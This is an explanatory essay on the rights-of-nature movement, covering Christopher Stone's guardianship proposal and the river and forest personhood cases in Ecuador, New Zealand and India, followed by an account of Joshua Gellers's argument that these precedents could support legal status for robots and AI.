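# Rights of Nature and River Personhood as a Precedent for the Legal Standing of AI

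## Legal standing and Christopher Stone's case for natural objects

Rights of nature are legal rights that laws and court rulings give to ecosystems, rivers or nature as a whole. The modern argument for them dates from 1972, when Christopher D. Stone, a law professor at the University of Southern California, proposed that forests, oceans and rivers be able to sue through guardians. Ecuador put rights of nature into its constitution in 2008, and in 2017 New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person. Nobody had to show that the river was sentient, meaning able to have experiences that feel good or bad.

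This is why the subject interests people who write about artificial intelligence. Whether any AI system is sentient is unknown and may remain so for a long time. If a claim in court depends on the capacity to feel, the legal position of AI has to wait for an answer. If it does not, a legislature could give an AI system some legal status before the question is settled, and Joshua C. Gellers, in *Rights for Robots* (2021), treats rivers as a precedent for doing so. The argument concerns legal status, or what courts will hear and enforce, which is a separate question from whether a thing's treatment matters for its own sake, its moral status.

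### Standing, legal persons and guardians

Legal standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. If a factory poisons a well, the well's owner has standing to sue, but a stranger who reads about it in the newspaper normally does not.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. Human beings are natural persons, whose basic rights the law recognises rather than creates. A juristic person, which some writers call a "fictional" or "artificial" person, is a legal person that the law creates for a purpose. The usual example is a company, which owns property, owes debts and sues in its own name, although it feels nothing and can act only through directors, employees and lawyers.

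A baby is a natural person and can feel, but cannot instruct a lawyer. If a careless driver injures a baby, a guardian brings the case. A guardian is a human or body with legal authority to act for something that cannot act for itself. The claim is still the baby's. The court measures the baby's injury, and the damages belong to the baby.

A legal person can lack standing. The Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation, is a corporation and often sues, but in 1972 it lost the most famous case in this field because it had not shown that it was among the injured.

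### Stone's proposal

Stone began *Should Trees Have Standing?* with a history of exclusions from legal rights. Roman fathers once had the power of life and death over their children. In 1854 California's highest court ruled that Chinese witnesses could not testify against white men, on the ground that nature had marked them as inferior. Two decades later a Wisconsin court refused to let a woman practise law and called such careers departures from the order of nature. Both courts presented a legal choice as a natural fact. Companies had seemed odd too, and in 1819 Chief Justice John Marshall was still remarking that they existed "only in contemplation of law". Stone wrote that each extension of rights had been "a bit unthinkable" beforehand. He argued that people resist giving a thing rights until they can value it for itself, which is hard to do while it has none.

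Stone's history of expanding legal rights is good evidence that a proposal can seem absurd and still be sound, but it gives only limited support to his case for natural objects. The children, women and Chinese witnesses were human beings whom the law had wronged, and a sceptic would dispute that a river has suffered a comparable wrong. Companies and ships are closer parallels to rivers, and lawmakers gave them legal status because it was useful.

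Stone did not argue that nobody may fell a tree, or that a river should have the same rights as a human being. At a minimum, he wrote, a legal right exists only if some public body will review actions that conflict with it. To be a holder of rights, a thing must also meet three conditions:

- legal action can begin at its behest;
- the court must take injury to it into account in deciding whether to grant relief;
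- the relief must run to its benefit.

Stone explained the conditions for holding a legal right by comparing two slave-holding societies. In one, if a man beats a slave, the master can sue him and recover the slave's lost market value. In the other, the slave can sue for his own pain and keep the money. The law discourages beatings in both societies, but the slave holds a right only in the second. By the same reasoning, a country can have strict pollution laws without its rivers having any rights.

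Under Stone's proposal, anyone who thought a natural object was in danger could ask a court to be appointed its guardian, much as relatives do for an adult who can no longer manage his or her affairs. Stone expected most applicants to be environmental groups. A river's guardian could inspect the site, monitor discharges, speak for the river at hearings on water standards and sue in its name. A defeat would bind the river, so a newly formed group could not bring the same case again. Courts could replace a guardian who had a conflict of interest. Stone conceded that guardians would be hard to supervise, because no human beneficiary would have a personal reason to watch them closely. He suggested giving that job to the attorney general, who already oversees charitable trusts.

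Damages would go into a trust fund controlled by the guardian, to pay for repairs, research and the guardian's fees. Stone added, almost in passing, that the fund could also pay judgments against the river, for instance when it floods a farm, so rights might bring liabilities too.

### A polluted stream under two sets of rules

The figures in this example are fictitious. A factory discharges waste into a stream. Forty landowners downstream each lose $500 a year, or $20,000 together. Restocking the stream with fish and cleaning its bed would cost $150,000 a year. Filters to stop the pollution would cost the factory $90,000 a year.

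| | Ordinary property law | Stone's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Any landowner who thinks $500 worth a lawsuit | The guardian, in the stream's name; landowners may sue too |
| What loss the court counts | The landowners' losses, at most $20,000 | The $150,000 cost of restoration, plus the landowners' losses |
| Who receives the money | The landowners | The stream's trust fund, and the landowners for their own losses |
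| The factory's cheapest course | Pay damages and go on polluting | Install the filters |

Under ordinary property law, there may be no case. The landowners may not care, may pollute the water themselves, or may depend on the factory for work. If they do win an order to stop the discharge, they can agree not to enforce it for any price between their $20,000 loss and the factory's $90,000 saving, and the stream gets nothing. Stone's scheme would make the stream a party to any settlement.

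Stone's scheme does not prohibit pollution. If filters cost $250,000 a year, the factory would do better to keep polluting and pay for the damage, and the trust fund would receive $150,000 a year for repairs. Stone accepted this because he thought some pollution was inevitable and aimed to make polluters bear its full cost.

The weak point in Stone's argument is how to put a figure on restoration. He imagined an oceanside nuclear plant whose warm water would kill a rare species of sea urchin, where preventing the harm would cost a million dollars a year. Few people would pay that, and sea urchins have no market price to use instead. One answer was to make the operator establish a colony elsewhere. Another was to have courts make a rough estimate, as they do for human pain and suffering. Stone acknowledged that courts making such an estimate would be deciding what society will value rather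 than reporting a market value.

### What a river wants

Stone argued that a guardian can judge what a natural object needs, and so what to ask a court for. He was responding to the fair objection that nobody can know what a river wants. He could tell from dry blades, yellowing and bald patches that his lawn needed water, with more confidence than the Attorney General can judge whether the United States "wants" to appeal against a ruling. Company directors likewise decide that the company wants to pay a dividend.

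Stone's reply does not rely on sentience. He dealt with animal pain separately, as something courts might add to the damages, and could not say how much it should count. The lawn example relies on needs, in that grass grows under some conditions and dies under others. The comparison with the United States relies on neither needs nor feelings, since a government has no biology and the Attorney General decides about appeals because the law gives that office the job. Stone wrote "wants (needs)" and did not separate the two arguments, but they are different, and the argument from needs is weaker. Even a lawn needs water only if we assume it ought to stay a lawn, since a drought that kills the grass may benefit the weeds.

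In the third edition of *Should Trees Have Standing?*, the book that grew out of his original article, Stone (2010) described a Florida power company that returned water to a river clean but warmer. Manatees and the plants they eat multiplied, while other species declined. Stone considered whether the river was better or worse off and wrote, "Humans prefer, not rivers." He proposed that the law define the state of the river that the guardian must protect, without reference to the river's own best interests. This keeps the guardian but no longer bases the role on the river's needs. Guardianship could therefore work for anything whose protected condition a legislature can specify, and the main dispute will be over which condition to specify and why.

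### *Sierra Club v. Morton*

Stone had the idea of legal standing for natural objects before he looked for a case in which it would change the result. A law librarian found one within half an hour. The US Forest Service had approved a $35 million Walt Disney resort in Mineral King, a wilderness valley in California's Sierra Nevada, and the Sierra Club had sued to stop it. A federal appeals court had ruled that the club lacked standing, and the case was headed to the Supreme Court. Justice William O. Douglas had agreed to write the preface to a forthcoming issue of the *Southern California Law Review* and would read the issue in draft, so Stone wrote quickly and the editors made room for his article.

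In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against the club in *Sierra Club v. Morton*. Four justices held that the party seeking review must be "himself among the injured", which the club had not claimed to be, and that harm to an interest the courts recognise is not enough. Douglas dissented. He cited Stone's article, called for the "conferral of standing upon environmental objects to sue for their own preservation", and said the case should be named *Mineral King v. Morton*. Justices Harry Blackmun and William Brennan also dissented. They would have let the club proceed on its own complaint or, failing that, accepted Douglas's approach.

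A dissent does not bind later courts, so *Morton* is authority for the rule that a plaintiff must have suffered injury, and it gives a valley no standing. The ruling also had little practical effect, because the club rewrote its complaint to describe its members' hiking and enjoyment of the scenery, and the trial court accepted it.

Lawyers began to file suits in the names of rivers, marshes and endangered birds, nearly always with a human or an organisation as co-plaintiff in case the court objected. The most useful ruling for Stone's theory came in 2004, when a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the US Navy's use of sonar that a lawyer had brought in the name of the world's whales, dolphins and porpoises. The judges found that Congress had not authorised animals to sue, but said that the Constitution did not prevent it from doing so, and pointed out that companies, ships and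 infants already appear in court. On that view, the obstacle is the lack of a statute. Stone welcomed the passage but doubted that the Supreme Court would agree, since companies and ships, unlike animals, were familiar litigants when the Constitution was written.

### Stone's later revisions

By 2010 Stone thought that part of his proposal had become less necessary. After *Morton*, courts became much more willing to hear suits from people who said that environmental damage had spoiled their own enjoyment of nature, so environmental lawyers had less need to name a river as plaintiff. The Supreme Court tightened the rules again in 1992, in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*, but a careful statement from a bird-watcher or a diver could still be enough to establish standing. Congress had also given public officials the power to sue polluters and spend the proceeds on restoration, which achieves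 much of what Stone's trust fund was for. Stone still preferred suits in nature's own name, partly because he found the alternative dishonest. He complained that a case about the killing of whales should not have to rest on a beach-walker's disappointment at seeing fewer spouts.

Stone also became more cautious about who should decide which things have guardians. If a guardian sued on behalf of trees that beetles were destroying because winters had grown warmer, a court might have to consider whether the beetles should have a guardian too. Stone had no principle for a judge to apply, and concluded that legislatures and public agencies should normally decide which things to protect and in what order.

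In the revision most relevant to AI, Stone argued that a thing can have legal rights without having moral rights, contrary to what many people assume. Companies have rights because the legal system works better that way, and nobody thinks they morally deserve them. Congress could give plankton legal rights purely for the sake of human beings, as an early warning of ecological collapse, and a guardian could then enforce those rights without proving harm to anybody. In an earlier sequel to the article, *Should Trees Have Standing? Revisited*, Stone had considered the hardest case, that of entities with no sentience at all. He found no logical barrier to giving them legal consideration, though this left open whether doing so would be wise or right.

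Stone wrote little about machines. In a footnote to the 1972 article, he invites readers to consider where the analysis might extend to "humanoids, computers, and so forth", but he doesn't develop the idea. He wrote slightly more in his 1987 book *Earth and Other Ethics*. According to *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022), Stone asked how law and morals should accommodate robots and artificial intelligence, then focused mainly on whether the manufacturer or the AI itself should be liable for the damage it causes. Later in the book, he used AI as an example of a thing with no feelings or interests, except in the thinnest sense, and argued that a guardian might still speak for it. The chapters he added to the 2010 edition of *Should Trees Have Standing?* are about climate, farming, the oceans and future generations.

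*A Thinking Man's Guide to the New Morality*, a *Los Angeles Times* (1987) review of Stone's book from that year, found little difference between a lake's right to remain intact and the human interest in clean water and scenery. If human interests explain the protection, the lake's right adds nothing to the moral case for it, and the same objection applies to robots. Stone could grant much of this and still defend the legal device, because his three conditions concern who may sue, what the court counts and where the money goes, and each can change the outcome whatever the motive behind the law. Writers on AI have made limited use of Stone's article so far. Harris searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities and found the article's title in 13, while 216 mentioned animals.

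## How Ecuador, New Zealand and India gave nature legal status

Stone came to prefer that legislatures and agencies, not judges, make these decisions. Nature received legal status from voters in Ecuador, parliament in New Zealand and judges in India. *Are Rights of Nature Working?*, an OpenGlobalRights article by researchers at New York University's law school, reports that by January 2024 supporters had pursued 493 rights-of-nature measures in 44 jurisdictions and in international bodies, and that about three quarters had succeeded.

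| | Ecuador | New Zealand | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted the status | Voters, in the 2008 constitution | Parliament, in 2017 | The High Court of Uttarakhand, in 2017 |
| Main ground | Nature's value in itself, an idea with indigenous roots | Māori custom, and a grievance against the state | The rivers' sacredness to Hindus, and their decline |
| What holds it | Nature as a whole, including any ecosystem | The Whanganui River system | The Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries |
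| Who may speak for it | Anyone | An office of two people | Three government officials |
| What it can claim | Existence, natural cycles and restoration | The rights of a legal person, but no ownership of water | The rights of a legal person |
| What followed | Some court victories, unevenly enforced | The arrangement remains in force | The Supreme Court suspended the ruling within four months |

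### Ecuador

In September 2008, nearly two thirds of Ecuadorian voters approved a new constitution. Article 10 of the *Constitution of Ecuador* (2008) recognizes nature as a holder of the rights the constitution gives it. Article 71 gives nature, or Pacha Mama (roughly, Mother Earth), the right to exist and to maintain and regenerate its cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes. Article 72 adds a right to restoration. Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could cause extinctions, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles. Article 74 still gives people the right to benefit from natural resources.

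Indigenous representatives and foreign environmental advocates helped shape the wording. Verfassungsblog (2021), a website on constitutional law, traces the wording to indigenous beliefs that people belong to nature and must live in harmony with it.

Any person, community, people or nationality may demand that public authorities respect these rights. A claimant need not have suffered any harm, so the Sierra Club could have sued over Mineral King without claiming that its members were harmed. But Ecuador appoints no guardian and nobody has a duty to sue, so the same rights are much less likely to be enforced for a river that no one cares about than for a famous one.

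The first successful case was over the Vilcabamba River in the southern province of Loja. The provincial government was building a road and dumping the excavated rock and soil in the river, without permits or an environmental assessment. Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle, two Americans who lived nearby, sued on the river's behalf. In 2011 the Provincial Court of Loja ruled in the river's favour because the government had failed to prove that the project would not permanently alter the ecosystem. Usually, the person suing has to prove the damage. The court ordered an end to the dumping and a plan to repair the river. The local government largely ignored the ruling, according to Cepeda-Hanley's *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, an assessment published by the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for rights of nature.

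#### The Los Cedros ruling

The leading case concerns Los Cedros, a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador that the state had protected in 1994. In 2017 the mining ministry granted the state mining company, ENAMI, two concessions in the area, and the environment ministry approved exploration under a permit meant for low-impact projects. The municipality of Cotacachi sued. A local judge dismissed the case as a purely administrative matter. On appeal, the provincial court cancelled the permit because the state had not consulted the neighbouring communities, but it did not examine the rights of nature.

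The case then went to the country's highest court, the Constitutional Court of Ecuador, which held in *Ruling No. 1149-19-JP/21* (2021) that the state had violated the forest's own rights. Seven judges voted in favour and two abstained, as Inside Climate News reported in *Ecuador's High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature*.

ENAMI and the environment ministry had argued that exploration had not damaged anything yet. The court replied that the constitution requires precaution. If an activity risks serious and irreversible harm, and scientists are uncertain about its effects, the state must act before the harm occurs. The judges also explained what it means to harm a forest. An ecosystem can absorb some disturbance, but beyond certain limits of rainfall, humidity, sunlight and other conditions, it loses its structure and can no longer renew itself. A court can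 use this standard to protect a forest without asking what the forest wants, the difficulty that troubled Stone.

The court banned mining and all other extraction in Los Cedros. It ordered the companies to remove anything they had built and to replant the forest at their own expense. It also gave the environment ministry six months to start work on a management plan with local people.

The provincial court had already cancelled the permit for lack of consultation, but a government can correct that by holding a consultation and then issuing a new permit. The rights of nature added the ban, because a consultation and a new permit cannot correct a violation of the forest's right to exist.

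OpenGlobalRights, drawing on visits to the forest, interviews and documents up to June 2024, reported that mining stopped the month after the ruling. The Ombudsman's Office, a public human rights body, had largely carried out the monitoring the court required of it, but the environment ministry had not implemented a management plan. A small scientific station had done most of the work of protecting the forest. It has watched for illegal activity there since 1988 and says it lacks the means to do so adequately.

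#### Ecuador's position in 2026

The Constitutional Court still applies the constitutional provisions. In judgment 27-21-JC/25, it found a violation of the rights of nature where a landowner had kept out workers trying to clean up environmental damage, according to the Center for Environmental Rights' *Ecuador Constitutional Court*. Lower courts have applied the provisions less reliably. In 2022 the provincial court in Loja refused to protect the Fierro Urco wetland, reasoning that a wetland is not a forest, although the reasoning in Los Cedros did not depend on the presence of trees.

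The government of President Daniel Noboa has meanwhile weakened the institutions that are supposed to carry out such rulings. Cepeda-Hanley describes the main steps. In July 2025 Noboa dissolved the environment ministry and moved its functions to the ministry responsible for energy and mines. That November more than 60% of voters rejected a proposal for an assembly to rewrite the constitution, which would have put the rights of nature at risk. In February 2026 the National Assembly voted 77 to 70 to replace environmental licences for mining projects with simpler authorisations. Indigenous and environmental groups quickly challenged the law in the Constitutional Court.

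### New Zealand

New Zealand's law on the Whanganui River came out of a dispute about who had authority over it. Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river (an iwi is a tribe), have maintained ever since that they never willingly gave up their rights in the river.

The state, called the Crown in New Zealand law, acted as if they had. From the 1880s it removed their eel and lamprey weirs to let steamboats through, and some people who tried to protect the weirs were convicted. A 1903 statute declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later the Crown diverted the river's headwaters for a hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi. From 1938 to 1962 Whanganui Iwi fought one of the longest cases in New Zealand's history. English law obliged them to claim ownership of the riverbed,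 although they regarded the river as a whole that included its bed, its water and themselves.

The Crown acknowledged all this and apologised in New Zealand's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. The settlement included $80 million in redress, according to the Environment Guide, a New Zealand reference site on environmental law.

#### What the Act created

Section 12 of the Act defines Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole", made up of the Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". Section 14 makes it a legal person with "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person".

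Recognizing the river as Te Awa Tupua and granting it legal personality are separate steps. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill called it "unusual" because it declared the river to be Te Awa Tupua, and the Māori Law Review (2016) commented that this description seemed to merge the two. In section 71 the Crown acknowledges that the recognition rests on the customs and knowledge of Whanganui Iwi. Legal personality is a device of English law, which Parliament added so that courts, councils and land registries would have something familiar to deal with.

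The guardian is Te Pou Tupua, an office of two people who act as the river's "human face". The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, a government minister nominates the other, and the two sides appoint both jointly. The guardians must act in the river's interests and in line with the Act's four values, one of which is the saying "I am the River and the River is me". They can take part in official proceedings that affect the river and manage its land. They are not personally liable for what they do in good faith.

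Stone had worried that nobody would supervise such guardians. New Zealand's Auditor-General audits Te Pou Tupua, which must also report to the iwi and hapū. Under the planning rules, even if Te Pou Tupua consents in writing to a project, the authority deciding on it must still consider its effects on the river, so a weak or careless guardian's consent does not remove the river's protection.

The river also has a fund, Te Korotete, to support its health and well-being. The Crown contributed $30 million, and applicants compete for the money. Te Awa Tupua had money from the start, unlike the trust fund Stone proposed, which would have depended on winning damages.

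#### Limits on the river's rights

Parliament transferred the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to Te Awa Tupua and prohibited their sale. Privately owned parts stayed with their owners, who may transfer them later by agreement. The transfer excluded roads, railways and structures such as bridges. Stretches of the bed in a national park remain under national park law.

The New Zealand Parliament did not give the river ownership of its water or fish. Existing property rights, public access, navigation and permits continued. Taking, damming or diverting the water does not require Te Pou Tupua's consent, although using the riverbed may. Legal personality therefore gave the river no veto over diversions like the one Whanganui Iwi had opposed for decades.

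Most of the river's influence comes from a duty on public officials. When they make decisions that affect the river under certain statutes, such as those on planning and conservation, they must take account of its status and values. They may treat these as decisive, but must still act consistently with the purpose of the statute they are applying.

Other interests also have a formal say in the strategy for the river. A group of up to 17 members prepares the strategy, with seats for iwi, local councils, conservation and tourism, and one for Genesis Energy, an electricity company.

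#### How the arrangement has worked

The legal structure has lasted through technical amendments, which took effect in July 2026 and left the river's legal personality, guardian and land in place. The New Zealand Parliament's *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which deals with other Whanganui claims, has a clause for land that may include parts of the riverbed belonging to Te Awa Tupua. The bill's drafters evidently treat the river as an ordinary landowner whose title they must respect.

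This is evidence that the device fits into the legal system, but not that the water is cleaner or that officials now make different decisions. Some critics in New Zealand consider the Act largely symbolic, and argue that making the river a person let the Crown avoid the harder question of whether Māori should govern it. The limits on water rights partly support that criticism. But the Act has given Whanganui Iwi a new, permanent role in choosing who speaks for the river.

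### India

On 20 March 2017, the day New Zealand's Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and Yamuna rivers legal persons. The case, *Mohd. Salim v. State of Uttarakhand*, began as a complaint about illegal building beside a canal. The judges thought that the two rivers, which are sacred to Hindus and badly polluted, were in danger of ceasing to exist, and that ordinary measures had failed.

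The Indian judges relied on an old rule about Hindu idols. In Indian law, a temple idol can own land, sue and owe tax, with a human manager acting for it, and no court has to decide whether the idol has a mind. When worshippers give land to a deity, the rule provides an owner that will not die, divide the property among heirs or sell it for private gain.

The judges also relied on a Supreme Court ruling from 2000, which held that the Guru Granth Sahib, the Sikh scripture, is a juristic person. The Court had reasoned that as society develops, the law may need to treat new things as persons, and that any entity, living or inanimate, could qualify. The High Court concluded that it could recognize the rivers as legal persons, as earlier courts had done with idols and the Guru Granth Sahib.

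The comparison with idols supports the High Court's power to create a legal person, but it fits rivers poorly in practice. An idol stays in one place, usually has property, and has a manager whose job is already defined, whereas the Ganges flows through several states and affects hundreds of millions of people. The court named three guardians: the director of the national programme to clean the Ganges, and Uttarakhand's chief secretary and advocate general. All three had a conflict of interest because they worked for governments that a river might need to sue.

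The state of Uttarakhand appealed to the Supreme Court. It pointed out that the High Court had given the rivers the duties and liabilities of a person as well as the rights, and asked whether the families of people who drowned in a Ganges flood could sue the chief secretary for damages. It also objected that its officials had no authority over the rivers in other states. In July 2017 the Supreme Court stayed the ruling, suspending the rivers' legal personality while the appeal was pending. The appeal was still undecided years later.

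A legislature could have dealt with liability in advance. New Zealand's Parliament protected the river's guardians from personal claims, exempted the river from some landowner liabilities and left others with the Crown. The stay therefore shows the danger of creating a legal person in a few paragraphs of a judgment, but it is weaker evidence against river personhood in general. It also did not affect the Supreme Court's statement in 2000 that any entity could qualify as a legal person.

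### Weak enforcement and obstructed development

Critics say that nature's rights achieve little because governments ignore them, and plenty of evidence from Ecuador supports this. *El duro precio del extractivismo en Ecuador* (Ceballos, 2026) cites central bank figures showing that the country's mineral exports reached about $4.2 billion in 2025, 35.4% more than the year before. Ceballos sees a contradiction in a state that recognises ecosystems as having rights but continues to turn them into business opportunities.

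The best reply is Los Cedros, where the mining stopped. Halting a project requires officials and companies to stop doing something, and outsiders can easily check whether they have, whereas a management plan needs money, staff and a willing ministry. Los Cedros also had scientists on site who would notice if the miners came back. The Vilcabamba had a court order too, but the local authority had no system for carrying it out. On this evidence, nature's rights are more useful for stopping a specific threat than for making a reluctant government look after a place.

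Other critics complain that the rights work too well and prevent development that people need. *What does it mean to give nature rights?* (Brookshire, 2026) describes a dispute over the Jambato harlequin toad, which was thought to be extinct in Ecuador until a child found the last surviving population in 2016. The toads live near the town of Angamarca, where residents were at first thrilled. Then work began on a road upgrade that local people wanted, which conflicted with the toad's survival. Brookshire notes that the people most affected by such cases, for good and ill, are often indigenous.

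Supporters can answer that the road work began without proper environmental safeguards, so the fault lay partly in how the authorities carried it out. They can also point to Article 74 and to the Constitutional Court's view that an ecosystem can absorb some disturbance. These are good answers where a road can take another route or a builder can adopt better methods, but they are less convincing where the choice is between the project and the species, as it was with the mine at Los Cedros. In such cases people lose income or a road, and the rights of nature include no means of compensating them.

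### Grounds other than sentience

Ecuador, New Zealand and India did not make sentience a condition of legal status, and evidence about whether a forest or river can feel would not have changed their decisions. Ecuador's court considered whether mining could damage a forest beyond recovery. New Zealand's Parliament was working out how to settle a claim with the people of the river. The judges in Uttarakhand considered whether the law could treat a sacred river as a legal person, as it treats an idol.

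All three, however, described what they were protecting as alive. Ecuador's constitution defines nature as the place where life exists and reproduces, New Zealand's Act calls the river a "living whole", and the Indian judges called the rivers living entities. Being alive is a much easier condition to meet than being sentient, and the idols in the Indian cases did not even have to be alive.

Each grant also depended on people who already valued what gained legal status. Indigenous movements had campaigned in Ecuador for decades, and Hindus had worshipped the Ganges long before the High Court ruled on its status. Whanganui Iwi already considered the Whanganui River important, and wanted the law to stop treating its bed, water and gravel as separate things with different owners.

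## Joshua Gellers's argument from rivers to robots

Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, had worked on environmental rights for about a decade before turning to machines. *Rights for Robots* asks under what conditions some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. It uses "robot" and "AI" more or less interchangeably, and its framework is meant for algorithms and drones as well. A few earlier writers had noticed that the rights of nature might bear on robots, but only in passing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

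1. Philosophers disagree about which mental property, such as consciousness or sentience, a thing needs in order to have rights, and nobody can reliably detect these properties in anything else.
2. The law has made legal persons of companies, ships, idols and rivers without looking for such properties, because doing so met some need of society.
3. The reasoning in at least some of those decisions covers artificial things as well as natural ones.
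4. Human beings have altered the planet so thoroughly that no meaningful line separates the natural environment from the built one.
5. Therefore some robots could become legal persons, and the law should be open to making them so where society needs it.

In later online comments, Gellers separated the question of whether robots could have rights from whether they should. The first depends mainly on what legislatures and courts have already done, while the second depends heavily on the claim about natural and built environments, which is much easier to reject. Someone can therefore accept that a parliament can make a robot a legal person and still think it a bad idea.

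### Why Gellers sets consciousness aside

Many writers on AI ethics hold that only conscious beings can have moral rights. Gellers finds consciousness described in the literature as a subjective state inside a brain, a feature of all matter, an interaction between an agent and its surroundings, or something that comes in degrees. He thinks we cannot tell from present evidence which account is right. Even if everyone agreed on a definition, the problem of other minds would remain, since we infer from other people's behavior that they are conscious and cannot check whether we are right. Yoshikazu Kanamiya, one of eight robotics experts Gellers consulted, told him that the field had no appropriate model of consciousness.

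Gellers concedes that sentience is easier to define, but objects that writers still disagree about what follows from it. A plant arguably has an interest in staying alive whether or not it feels anything. He cites the animal rights lawyer Steven Wise, who believes that common law judges will accept autonomy, but not sentience, as sufficient for legal personhood.

These are good reasons not to make courts wait for a theory of consciousness, but weaker reasons to think that consciousness does not matter. Doctors give anaesthetics to prevent pain even though they cannot measure it directly.

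Lawmakers can avoid the problem because they have long created legal persons, such as ships, for practical purposes. A ship's owner might live abroad, out of reach of the local courts, so the law let an injured party sue the ship itself and have it seized. American judges treated the vessel as the offender even if its owner had never authorised the offence. Nobody thought the ship had a mind. Its legal status gave other people something to sue, so it is a better precedent for holding an AI system liable than for protecting one.

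Gellers calls the general ground "societal need" and sees two weaknesses in it. Courts tend to act only after damage has occurred, and unelected judges who redefine "person" whenever they see a need may make the law unstable and override the voters.

### Four court rulings

Gellers's evidence from the rights of nature comes from four court rulings and omits the Whanganui Act, a statute. The omission is significant because New Zealand's arrangement has lasted, and its terms are so specific to one river and its people that little about artefacts can be inferred from them.

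| Ruling | The complaint | What the court relied on | What could gain legal status, as Gellers reads the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wheeler*, Ecuador, 2011 | Road debris in the Vilcabamba River | The constitution and indigenous ideas | Natural things |
| Atrato River, Colombia, 2016 | Pollution from illegal mining and logging | The constitution, treaties and indigenous ideas | Natural things |
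| Ganges and Yamuna, India, 2017 | Decline of two sacred rivers | Indian case law and religious belief | Anything |
| Himalayan glaciers, India, 2017 | Pollution of the Ganges and other natural features | Indian, foreign and international law, and religious belief | Anything |

In the Atrato case, indigenous and Afro-descendant communities in the Chocó region used a fast procedure for protecting fundamental rights to complain that miners and loggers were dumping harmful chemicals in the river and endangering their water, food and children. The claim failed at first, partly over standing, before it reached Colombia's Constitutional Court. The court held that nature is "a subject of rights". It relied on biocultural rights, under which ethnic communities look after their territories according to their own laws and customs. Gellers thinks this reasoning could extend to other things that matter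 to a culture, whatever they are made of, but acknowledges that the court did not go that far.

The glaciers case arose from a complaint by a lawyer, Lalit Miglani, about pollution of the Ganges. After the High Court of Uttarakhand made the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons, Miglani asked the same two judges to extend that status to the Himalayas, their glaciers and other waters. They agreed, and also included forests, air, meadows and springs. They cited climate change, duties to future generations and a 2014 New Zealand statute that had given legal status to Te Urewera, a national park of spiritual importance to the Tūhoe people. They also held that polluting these parts of nature is legally equivalent to harming a human being.

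Gellers concludes that the Latin American rulings support legal status only for natural things. He reads the Indian rulings as extending to artefacts, including intelligent machines, "provided society has a need for doing so", because the judges wrote that any entity could become a juristic person if society required it. He warns that four cases are too few for general conclusions, and that each began with alleged harm to humans as well as to nature. In an article on the same three countries, *Earth system law and the legal status of non-humans in the Anthropocene*, he argues more broadly that theory and practice support legal status for both natural and artificial things.

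### The framework for deciding who is a person

The book's "multi-spectral" framework has four kinds of personhood and six groups of criteria.

| Kind of personhood | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological | Mentality | Consciousness, sentience, and intentionality (having mental states about something) |
| Moral | Autonomy | Intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will |
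| Relational | Contextuality and physicality | The thing's place in social life and its surroundings; its material and appearance |
| Legal | Capacity and utility | The ability to hold rights and burdens; the practical benefits of treating the thing as a person |

Gellers sets no minimum for any criterion. He writes that a robot with sufficient "capacity and/or utility" in its context may qualify as a legal person, so usefulness alone can apparently be enough.

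In this framework, sentience counts directly towards psychological personhood, which affects moral personhood. It can also affect legal personhood through capacity, which often depends on consciousness and other mental properties. But sentience is not required, so a robot that everyone agrees feels nothing could still become a legal person.

The framework also considers a thing's properties as they seem to whoever encounters it. This realistically describes how people come to care about machines, but it is a doubtful basis for status, since a manufacturer could strengthen a robot's case by giving it a sadder voice.

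### Built things as part of the environment

Gellers adds an environmental ethic to explain why anyone should be open to including machines. He draws on writers about the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch defined by human influence on the planet. They argue that if no part of nature is free of that influence, it makes little sense to treat nature and human society as separate. On this view, roads, buildings and robots belong to the environment as much as forests do. Gellers also draws on New Materialism, a school of philosophy that attributes some capacity to act to all matter, and on Cree, Lakota and Shinto traditions in which objects may have spirits or be kin to human beings. Under his ethic, actions are right if they tend to deliver "inclusion, compassion, and resilience" to everything in the shared environment.

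Gellers acknowledges that none of the four courts redefined nature to include built things. He adds that doing so may be unnecessary in practice, since the Indian rulings would allow an artefact to become a legal person anyway. A lawyer could therefore argue for a robot's personhood without relying on the ethic.

The ethic also has trouble explaining why some parts of the environment should be protected from others. People mostly use the rights of nature to defend rivers and forests against roads and mines, but if the road and the river are both part of the environment, there must be some other reason to side with the river. The ethic relies on vulnerability to make this distinction. That works for a river, but a robot's vulnerabilities depend on how it was designed, and its designers could often remove them, for example by giving it a better battery.

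### Fi-Do, the robot dog

To show how the framework applies, Gellers imagines an elderly woman who lives alone with a robot dog called Fi-Do, short for "Fidelity-to-Dog". She has lost much of her sight to cataracts. She talks to Fi-Do all day and cheers up when it barks back or settles beside her on the couch. While she is out buying groceries, a burglar takes some valuables and Fi-Do's expensive charging station. She cannot recharge the dog, and it stops moving. Gellers asks whether Fi-Do has rights and whether the burglar violated them.

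The analysis begins with the woman's relationship with Fi-Do, the robot dog she has named and depends on for company. Because she sees poorly, its yelp when it bumps into a wall may persuade her more than its apparent intentions do. Their society may attach spiritual value to dogs or to technology. Fi-Do also depends on others for power. All of this bears on its relational and moral personhood.

To assess legal personhood, Gellers considers Fi-Do's capacity and the usefulness of letting it file a claim, but he does not give a verdict. A claim might deter burglars from stealing elderly people's companions, or encourage people to treat robots and live animals more humanely. Legislators or judges could then specify Fi-Do's rights.

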